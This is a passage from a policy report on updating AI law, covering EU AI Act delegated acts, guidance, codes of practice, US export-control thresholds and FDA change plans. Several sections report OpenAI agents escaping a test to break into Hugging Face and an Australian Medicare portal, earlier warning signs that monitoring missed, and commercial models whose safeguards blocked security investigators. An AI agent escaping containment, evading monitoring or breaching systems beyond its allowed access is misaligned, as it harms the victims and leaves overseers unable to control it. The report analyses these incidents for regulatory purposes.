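A clear duty to report near-misses would more plausibly have helped. According to Küsters, OpenAI had found and shut down an earlier sign of the same behaviour, which its monitoring had missed for about two months. The behaviour returned within two days, and the break-in followed. If the law had required OpenAI to report that discovery and explain its fix, someone outside the company could have asked whether it was safe to continue the test. Even then, the regulator would have needed to react within days.

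Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison fits because the hardest tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities also happen before release, when the Act's coverage is weakest.

A lawsuit under general law asks a court to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again, claiming that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the claim without merit. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) considers it unclear how computer misuse offences apply when the attacker is an AI agent. In Europe, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and Jahangir (2026) interviews Benifei about the gaps this has left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

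### A Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

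Australia had no AI statute, so no legal definition covered the agent and its developer had no AI-specific duties. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but the duty falls on whoever holds the data, which here was the public body that nobody had told. Cybersecurity rules in other countries often work the same way, because their drafters assumed that the attacker would be a criminal who would never file a report. An AI developer, however, is a registered company with lawyers and a security team, and it can discover from its own records that its agent has broken into someone's system.

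Foreign AI laws were not much use to Australia either. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California joined them in January 2026. Reports under these laws go to each jurisdiction's own authorities, and a minor breach in Canberra would be unlikely to meet the EU's or California's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI wrote in late July that it was notifying the owners of services its models had entered, but under its own policy.

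A duty to tell the victim applies only after a breach, so it would not have prevented this one. It could have shortened the three months of silence, during which the government couldn't check what the agent had seen or fix the vulnerability. How much time it would have saved depends on when OpenAI found out. If the company discovered the breach only in September, a reporting deadline would have saved almost no time, and the useful rule would have been one requiring it to monitor its agents.

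### Which incidents get into the record

These cases are not a random sample. Küsters observes that the public knows about the Hugging Face breach only because two companies chose to describe it. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident four months after it happened. When Stan described the Hugging Face breach on 28 July as the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company, the older RubyGems and Medicare incidents were not yet public.

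Journalists and researchers also prefer incidents that are new, severe or embarrassing to a famous company. When a rule works, there is usually nothing to report. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a test that the AI Act requires and fixes it, no database records the event. A list of incidents therefore does not show how the rate of harm differs with and without a rule. For four cases that fit the theory of legal lag, there could be forty others in which the law was adequate. Cause is also hard to establish in the companion chatbot deaths, because millions of teenagers used such apps and no one has a reliable estimate of how many would have come to harm without them.

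### What early or broad rules cost

Rules that arrive too early or cover too much also do harm, which is even harder to see because nobody reports a product that never existed. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues measured some of this harm in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the available apps left and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have deserved to go. The loss of new apps is more serious, since nobody could have known which of them would succeed.

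Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is a smaller case whose effects are easier to measure. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, and people in Italy turned to tools that evade such blocks. Much of the disruption ended within a few days, as did much of the ban's effect.

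Cost figures for the AI Act itself are mostly forecasts. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or between 5% and 9% of the price in total. These figures come from the institution that proposed the law, and they leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, which a study for the Commission put at €193,000 to €330,000. That sum would matter little to a large company but could put a start-up out of business.

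A broad rule can also harm the people it is meant to protect. On the day he signed California's companion chatbot law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, saying its broad wording might ban minors from using them at all. Companies' own restrictions caused a similar problem at Hugging Face. When its security staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to switch to an open model on their own computers. A statute that banned AI from handling attack material could block every defender's work in the same way, including work done with open models.

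Reporting duties also burden companies and regulators. HSF Kramer advises companies to expect several reporting deadlines to run at once after an incident involving an agent. If the definition covered every unintended action by an agent, the AI Office could receive far more reports than its staff could read. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for the high-risk duties that lawmakers have since postponed, lists an "early warning system" as one purpose of reporting, and such a system has to include some events that turn out to be harmless.

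Most of the measured costs come from rules that applied to a whole industry or shut off a whole product. The duties missing from the four cases were much narrower: a filter on one kind of image, a procedure for suicidal users, and a notice to the owner of a system that a developer's agent has entered. None would have required a threshold or a new definition of AI. A notice takes some staff time and causes the developer some embarrassment, and the Commission has tried to reduce the legal risk by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Fear of regulating too early is a weak reason to delay duties like these.

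## Experience with binding updates: delegated acts and thresholds set by regulators

Legislatures sometimes let another body change part of a law, such as a number or a list, without a new statute. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over selected provisions. South Korea's cabinet can change the country's compute threshold by decree, and American presidents raised a limit on computer exports six times between 1996 and 2002. Unlike guidance, these changes are binding on companies.

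### The procedure in Article 97

The European Commission's *Article 97* page gives the rules for delegated acts under the AI Act, as amended in July 2026. The Commission drafts an act and consults experts named by the member states. When it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

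Under the EU treaties, a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Either body can reject the whole act but cannot amend it.

Article 97 sets a time limit only for scrutiny. The other times below are estimates for a simple change, such as a new compute threshold, and assume that the Commission already has the evidence it needs.

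| Step | Limit in Article 97 | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | None | 2 months |
| Consulting national experts, and usually four weeks of public comment | None | 1 month |
| Revision, internal approval, translation and adoption | None | 1 month |
| Scrutiny by Parliament and Council | 3 months, or 6 if either extends it | 3 months |
| Publication in the Official Journal | None | 2 weeks |

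A delegated act therefore takes about seven and a half months, or ten and a half with an extension. The Digital Omnibus, an ordinary statute, took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. The comparable period for a delegated act, which starts when the Commission has settled its text, is only three and a half months. The Omnibus was also unusually quick for a statute, since the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication.

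At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest training runs would grow about 2.6-fold in those seven and a half months. A new threshold would therefore be slightly out of date when it took effect, but this delay is minor compared with the three years since negotiators settled on 10²⁵.

The Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about May 2029. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the first term ends. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force survive. A Parliament that disliked a new threshold could therefore prevent further changes, but restoring the old one would require a statute.

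### What the Commission can change

| Provision | What a delegated act can do |
|---|---|
| Article 51 | Amend the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks and indicators |
| Article 52 | Update the criteria for designating single models |
| Article 53 | Set methods of measurement and update the documentation that model providers must keep |
| Article 6 | Change the conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk duties |
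| Article 7 | Add uses to the high-risk list or remove them |
| Articles 11, 43 and 47 | Update technical documentation, assessment procedures and the declaration of conformity |
| Article 2, since July 2026 | Limit some high-risk duties where a product law protects people equally well |
| Article 30, since July 2026 | Adjust how national authorities notify the bodies that assess products |

Article 3 is not on the list, so the Commission cannot change the definition of an AI system, a general-purpose model or any other term defined there. It cannot add a banned practice either. Lawmakers therefore had to use the Omnibus to narrow "safety component" and ban nudification apps. The EU treaties require this division because they allow a legislature to delegate only the non-essential elements of a law.

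Delegated acts cannot fix most of the faults in the incident cases. Article 3 defines "serious incident", so only a statute can oblige developers to report an escape that does no great harm. A statute is also needed to bring models used only in-house clearly within the Act. The Commission can add high-risk uses, but only within eight existing areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A coding agent that can deploy software falls under none of them in ordinary use, however much damage it could do.

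Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to keep the list of bans under review, though the Commission cannot change the list itself. Parliament and the Council cited that article when they added the new ban. The review requirement probably played a small part, since nudification apps were already in the headlines and a suitable bill was before Parliament.

### A power nobody has used

The Commission appears to have adopted no delegated acts under the AI Act by December 2026. A European Parliament Research overview updated on 21 October 2026 presents the Digital Omnibus as the amendment to the Act since 2024. Article 51 still has its original threshold in the text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, which is current to 27 July 2026. An act adopted in the autumn could still be in its objection period, but there is no public sign of one.

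The Commission had been prompted to update the threshold. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the threshold should be "adjusted over time". In February 2025, before any duty on general-purpose models applied, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the threshold as undermined by efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning, and the Commission as short of resources.

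By that summer France and Germany had joined in, seeking a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules because it could change the threshold alone. The simplification became law the following July, but the threshold has not changed.

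The Commission also had expert advice from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who recommended regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold continuously. Their recommendation appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research service published in October 2025.

In an internal note from February 2026, the Commission ranked the year's secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The top priority was an implementing act, which applies a law without amending it, on procedure and safeguards for the Commission's enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. This made sense because enforcement was due in August and a fine imposed without proper procedure would be easy to overturn. The review of the compute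 threshold was also a priority. The criteria for systemic risk, energy reporting and codes of practice were among the items put off, though it was unclear whether they would be delayed past 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold.

So far the delay has probably done little harm to safety, since a fixed threshold covers more models as training budgets grow. The French and German governments wanted a higher threshold, which would have released some models from testing duties. The harm will grow as efficient developers reach dangerous capabilities below 10²⁵, and by then the criteria for designating individual models will matter more than the threshold.

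### Designating a single model

The Commission can classify a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold for all models. Article 51, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, allows it to decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

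Suppose a company distils a powerful model into a small one, using 8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The small model does as well on hacking tests as models trained with forty times as much compute, and 12,000 European businesses sign up for it. It is far below the threshold, so nothing in the Act makes its provider test it for dangerous abilities. The Commission could designate the model because of its test results or its reach, since Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market from 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider would then have the same duties as the largest developers.

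Such a model is hard to find because its provider has no duty to notify the Commission or to run the tests that would reveal the danger. The Commission therefore depends on public benchmarks, complaints and the panel, which it appointed only in June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members have since contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. On 23 November they were still deciding the scope of their first work, in areas such as cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no alerts or designations.

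Even a well-staffed Commission could use this power only on general-purpose models as the Act defines them, so a research prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside it.

### Review dates, decrees and triggers

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. If the definitions need updating, the department reports its recommendations to the legislature.

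The department cannot change a definition itself. If it recommended a lower threshold in January 2027, the legislature would have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect in January 2028. New York and Illinois, which use the same threshold, would then have to amend their own laws or accept a different threshold from California's. Still, the department has to review the definition by a known date, and its first report is well timed, coming weeks after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less compute than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

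South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the figure for its compute threshold to a cabinet decree, which the cabinet can amend after a public notice that normally lasts 40 days. The National Assembly has no veto. A change should therefore take a few months, with less legislative control than in the EU. The law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to judge whether the cabinet will use this power.

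Another method, from financial regulation, is to set triggers for reviewing a threshold. The EU requires companies that trade derivatives above certain amounts to use central clearing houses. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission adopted an act that set new amounts and added mechanisms that trigger a review of them. An AI version might require a review whenever the largest known training run had grown tenfold since the last review, which at Epoch's rate would be every 18 months. Officials would have to look at the threshold then, but would be free to decide what to do about it.

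### Thirty years of moving a limit on computers

American export controls on high-performance computers are the longest record of officials moving a computing threshold. The government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export machines above a set limit to countries it considered a concern. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

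Congress distrusted this arrangement and could intervene because the constitution gives it power over foreign commerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explains. The defence act for 1998 made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The act also required the president to give Congress a justification for any change to the threshold and wait 180 days before the change took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

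| Announced | Limit for tier 3 countries (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 2,000 | 1.3-fold |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3-fold |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The first three figures are the lower limit, for military buyers, and the others apply to all buyers. The limit did not change for three and a half years, then rose five times in 30 months, a 95-fold increase over the six years. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, they improved only 16-fold in that time. Part of the difference arose because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine.

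Because of the notice period, the notification level of 12,500 took effect only in August 2000, six months after its announcement and in the same month that the president announced a licence limit of 28,000. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted that the new licence limit applied immediately because the notice period covered only notifications. The next change went more smoothly. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) put into effect a limit of 85,000 announced on 10 January and ended the matching notifications from 20 March, ten weeks later.

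GAO reviewed these decisions repeatedly and usually found fault with them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that such computers were already too widespread to control. The study also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. Before the increase, the government issued as many as 395 computer export licences a year, and the number fell afterwards.

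The president's report on the July 1999 increase did not fully meet Congress's requirements, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). GAO's full audit listed the speeds of computers on sale alongside the speeds that support military applications, which is the kind of information such a decision needs. GAO's *Export Controls* (February 2000) made the more basic criticism that the executive branch had never clearly stated which national security interests the limits protected. Without such a statement, nobody could tell whether a particular limit was right.

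The auditors' report of December 2000 went further and judged the whole system ineffective, because a foreign government could buy many slower machines, none of which needed a licence, and link them into a cluster faster than anything the controls allowed. Westin's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), testimony to a Senate committee on GAO's behalf, reported that Congress remained uneasy about the reasons for the changes. Ten months later the president more than doubled the limit again. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that his justification was inadequate and left out issues relevant to the decision, and it called for more thorough analysis. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

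American officials changed the export-control threshold for computers often and without difficulty, but they always raised it, usually because faster computers had become widely available. That is a reasonable argument for export controls, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. It works badly for AI testing requirements. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers needs testing just as much when thirty others can do the same, so the number of models above a testing threshold is a poor reason to raise it.

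The clusters are the more worrying precedent for compute thresholds. Six increases kept the limit up to date, but the unit stopped measuring what mattered. Training compute could also become a poor measure as developers get more of a model's ability from the computation it uses while running. Reviewers who consider each year only whether to raise 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would miss this, so they also need the power to question the measure. It is unclear whether the higher limits harmed American security, because GAO could not establish how enough of the computers were used to settle the question.

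### How much to trust officials with the threshold

Critics of delegation object that it lets officials make choices that belong to elected legislators. In the EU, the veto is hard to use, because an objector needs an absolute majority within a few months on a subject that few members follow. But the powers cover only numbers, lists and criteria, and either Parliament or the Council can withdraw them. The American record suggests that the quality of the reasons for a change matters more than the length of the wait. Congress's auditors publicly reported that the case for an increase was weak, so Congress did not have to pass a law against it to find out. The Commission does not have to submit its reasons for a new threshold to an independent auditor, but it could ask the scientific panel to publish an opinion on each change.

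Companies object that they cannot plan around a threshold that changes. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the problem goes deeper because the AI Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" that stands in for what nobody knows about these models. This criticism fits designation, where a provider may not know that it is covered until the Commission decides, better than it fits a published threshold with a start date. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts. Regulators could likewise give developers early notice by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after a set date.

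Thresholds are easier to raise than to lower, which favours weaker rules. A higher threshold removes duties, so officials can apply it at once, as the president did with export licences in August 2000. A lower one imposes duties and needs a transition period, which gives opponents time to organise. Given this and the pressure from France and Germany, a threshold that is easy to change will probably move mostly upwards. Industry also influences legislatures, as the Omnibus shows, but changing one number attracts less attention than a bill. Requiring officials to name the danger a threshold guards against, and to show that the danger has shrunk before raising the threshold, would help more than another veto.

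The best-supported objection is that officials leave their powers unused. Article 51 says that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds, but only "when necessary", and it sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change is necessary. In July 2026 lawmakers added a power to limit high-risk duties that overlap with product law, and the Commission must adopt the delegated acts that do this by 2 August 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission therefore has a deadline for lightening companies' duties but none for updating the threshold that decides which models get tested for dangerous abilities. Parliament and Council could correct this the next time they amend the Act by adding one sentence that requires the Commission to publish a yearly decision on the threshold, with reasons, even if it decides to leave the threshold unchanged.

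## Experience with non-binding updates: guidance, codes of practice and quick standards

The European Commission has published several non-binding documents on the AI Act, though it has not used its power to amend the Act's compute threshold. It has issued guidelines on what counts as an AI system, on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and on transparency, and a long draft on high-risk systems. Experts it appointed have written two codes of practice. None of these documents needs a legislature's approval, so they should be the quickest way to keep the Act usable as it ages.

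### What guidance can and cannot do

Guidance is most useful where a statute's wording is unclear. The AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk but exempts some that do only narrow or preparatory work. Mayer Brown summarises examples from the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a manager has chosen can be exempt, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. A tool that spots discriminatory wording in a job advert is not high-risk.

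The draft is also relevant to the imaginary Dublin company whose email agent ended up rejecting lorry drivers. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, count as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a CV screener into four agents that each look harmless.

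The European Commission cannot use guidance to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, so a coding agent that can deploy software stays off it. Guidance also does not bind courts. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Guidance partly binds the body that issues it. In competition cases the Court has held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without giving reasons, though national authorities may. This makes guidance a fairly dependable way to narrow a rule in practice, but a much less dependable way to extend one. When the Commission reads a duty narrowly, companies outside that reading have little reason to worry, because the main enforcer has more or less promised not to act against them and few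 others are in a position to object. When it reads a duty broadly, the first company fined can challenge the reading in court.

### The European record

Published accounts give conflicting dates for these documents. Mayer Brown's update of July 2026 dates the GPAI guidelines to 18 July 2026 in its introduction and to 28 April 2026 further down. The European Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025, and SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) appeared three days later. The 2025 date is correct, so the guidelines came out 15 days before the duties they explain took effect, not most of a year after, as Mayer Brown's dates would imply.

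The transparency guidelines were finished equally close to the deadline. The Commission published a draft on 8 May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, 2026) and the final version on 20 July, 13 days before the duties applied (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Companies could prepare from the draft, but some of its wording changed.

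The Commission released its guidelines on the definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, but they are formally dated 29 July 2025.

The high-risk guidelines are the clear failure. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gives their due date as 2 February 2026. Three days earlier, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) still listed them among the Commission's plans for the year. The European Commission (2026) published a draft for feedback on 19 May, 15 weeks late, so companies can't yet rely on its examples. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

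Late guidance can delay the law itself, since Parliament and Council cited missing guidance when they postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission may also have felt less urgency after it proposed the postponement in November 2025. The duties covered by the GPAI and transparency guidelines had fixed start dates, and both sets of guidelines came out shortly before them.

### Whether the transparency guidelines ignore agents

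Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with AI. Nair (2026), in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, argues that the guidelines, the accompanying code of practice and the Commission opinion do not address agents. According to Nair, the guidelines leave open where in a chain of automated actions an agent must disclose that it is AI.

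The text contradicts this. Paragraph 31 covers only agents, and its examples of work in which they may meet people are booking, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

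Nair's own example is an agent that consults five sources, drafts a document and submits it to another company's platform. Under the guidelines, the agent need not identify itself to the sources if only machines handle its requests, because the Commission excludes calls between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person. It must identify itself when it submits the document if someone at the platform is likely to deal with it. Nair's point about the code is better supported, but the code covers marking and labelling content, and a synthetic image needs the same mark whether a chatbot or an agent made it.

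A better criticism is that the guidelines may ask for too much. Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not mention the person behind it. The Commission justifies disclosing that person too as necessary for accountability when people delegate authority to software. The policy is sensible, but a provider that refused to name its customers would have a reasonable case in court.

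The duty would also have done little in the incidents of 2026. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it did not know whose AI was responsible. A rule that agents must name the party they act for would not normally apply to such a break-in, because the agent is mostly dealing with machines. The duty also doesn't cover what an agent does after it identifies itself, so an agent that does so and then deletes the wrong database has still complied with Article 50.

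### How far "existing" stretches

Companies that publish deepfakes must label them. Article 3 defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. On an ordinary reading, an advert for vitamin pills that shows a doctor invented by an image generator contains no deepfake, because the doctor is not an existing person.

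The Commission reads the word differently. Its final guidelines require only that the subject exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The draft did not include "plausibly", as the trade association European Outdoor Group notes in its list of changes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had already called the draft an expanded reading. The invented doctor needs a label under both the draft and the final guidelines.

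The rule's purpose supports this reading. Lawmakers wanted to prevent deception, and an invented doctor can deceive a patient just as a cloned one can. Courts sometimes read definitions according to their purpose, as the House of Lords did when it held that a British law on fertilised embryos also covered embryos created by cloning.

The argument against the Commission's reading is that it makes the word "existing" almost redundant. The Commission's examples of content outside the definition are dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided, which would rarely fool anyone. Most of them are already excluded by the separate requirement that content falsely appear authentic. A court that wants every word of the definition to have an effect might limit it to real people and places. The Commission's reading is defensible for human faces and voices, where the deception is worst, and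 weaker for an invented forest. Until a court rules, a company that ignores the reading risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

The Commission did not try to change limits that lawmakers had made explicit. The Act's definition of a deepfake lists image, audio and video, so a fabricated article is not a deepfake, however convincing. A separate labelling duty covers text, but only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that this includes individuals who spread deepfakes on social media. The Commission could interpret one ambiguous adjective broadly through guidance, but covering those individuals would take a statute.

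### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act states the duties of GPAI developers in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, more than 1,400 people took part, and the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Work began on 30 September 2024 and was supposed to end in April 2025 (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The experts finished on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties began.

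Nine months is still quick for a document that covers documentation, copyright, and the safety and security of the most capable models. It is about a quarter of the time the first harmonised standard took.

For companies that sign the code of practice, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to it, and it promised not to hold lapses in the first year against those acting in good faith. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's.

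Among the large American developers, Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports. The Commission answers that the code adds no obligations, which is formally right, since nobody has to sign. But a regulator that asks Meta to measure itself against the code is still using it as a standard for a company that rejected it.

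In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By September it listed 21; eight names were gone and one was new. None of the eight was a leading model developer, and the list doesn't show whether they withdrew. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so the code covers only some makers of open models.

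The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027. Companies must then sign the new version to adhere to it, and they may withdraw at any time. Nobody can block a revision in a vote, but each company can refuse to sign a stricter one. The experts who revise the code will know this and may avoid stricter terms as a result.

The current edition of the code already needs interpretation. One of its commitments requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal study of that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a detailed checklist, because it considered this the part that most needed clarification.

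In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others object that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

### Why the code gives no presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards matters most in a dispute. If a company follows a harmonised standard, an authority that disagrees with it has to show that it broke the law anyway, while a signatory of the code still has to persuade the AI Office that it complies. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission nevertheless presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards.

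Harmonised standards and the code differ in legal effect because they are made differently. Harmonised standards go through national votes and a Commission check, and in *James Elliott*, a 2016 case about building materials, the Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law and so can interpret them. Experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the code, and the Commission and a board of national representatives then judged it adequate. That procedure saved years, but giving the code the same legal effect as a harmonised standard would let the Commission pick the people who decide what the law requires.

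The second code, on marking AI-generated content, is voluntary, but the Commission could have imposed common rules on everyone through a binding implementing act if it had found the code inadequate. Companies that preferred to help write the rules therefore had a reason to make the code good enough. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) dates the code to 10 June 2026 and the Commission's favourable opinion to 8 July.

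### NIST and Singapore

The American standards agency NIST published its general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, too early to take much account of ChatGPT. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion on generative AI. The *Generative AI Profile* came out on the deadline, 26 July 2024. It describes twelve risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions.

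The profile outlived the order and has acquired some legal effect in Texas. The state's AI law gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the profile. The law cites the "most recent version", so the defence changes when NIST updates its text, whereas California's driverless car rules stayed tied to an old edition.

When officials can easily improve a text, they can also easily weaken it. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Three of the profile's twelve risks concern information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impact.

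Singapore moved first on agents. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026, when the Commission's public position on agents was a preliminary answer on a web page. IMDA advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, to require human approval at significant points, and to test and monitor agents in use. It also warns that people who supervise agents come to trust them too readily, like the Antwerp office manager who clicks "approve" 300 times.

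Singapore's guidance deals with permissions, so it comes closer to what made agents dangerous in 2026 than anything in the EU's transparency guidelines. But Singapore has no general AI statute, so a company that ignores the guidance and gives its agent unrestricted access to a customer database breaks no AI law.

### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to medical devices in advance, which avoids rewriting rules each time a product changes. A device normally needs a new submission after a significant modification. That works for a hip implant but is a poor fit for software that improves as its maker retrains it. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker's first application describes the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA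 authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission.

The plan for software that looks for pneumonia on X-rays from one brand of scanner might allow the release of a version retrained for two more brands, but only if it finds at least 90% of cases in a fresh set of images from each. A version that meets this threshold can be released the same week, but one that also looks for tumours needs a new submission.

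The system took more than five years to set up. The FDA raised the idea in April 2019, Congress authorised it in December 2022, and the FDA issued the final guidance for AI devices on 4 December 2024. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, but an authorised plan limits what a device's maker may change without returning to the FDA.

Similarly, the AI Act doesn't treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and assessed it at the start. Frontier developers could use such a plan for a model's tools and permissions, stating beforehand which tests it must pass before it gets access to the internet. But the FDA can offer makers something in return for a plan because it decides whether a device may be sold, whereas no regulator in Europe or America approves AI models before release. A maker can also plan only for changes it can describe, so a plan couldn't cover the drift that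 Nannini and colleagues thought would put some agents beyond compliance.

### Quicker documents at ISO

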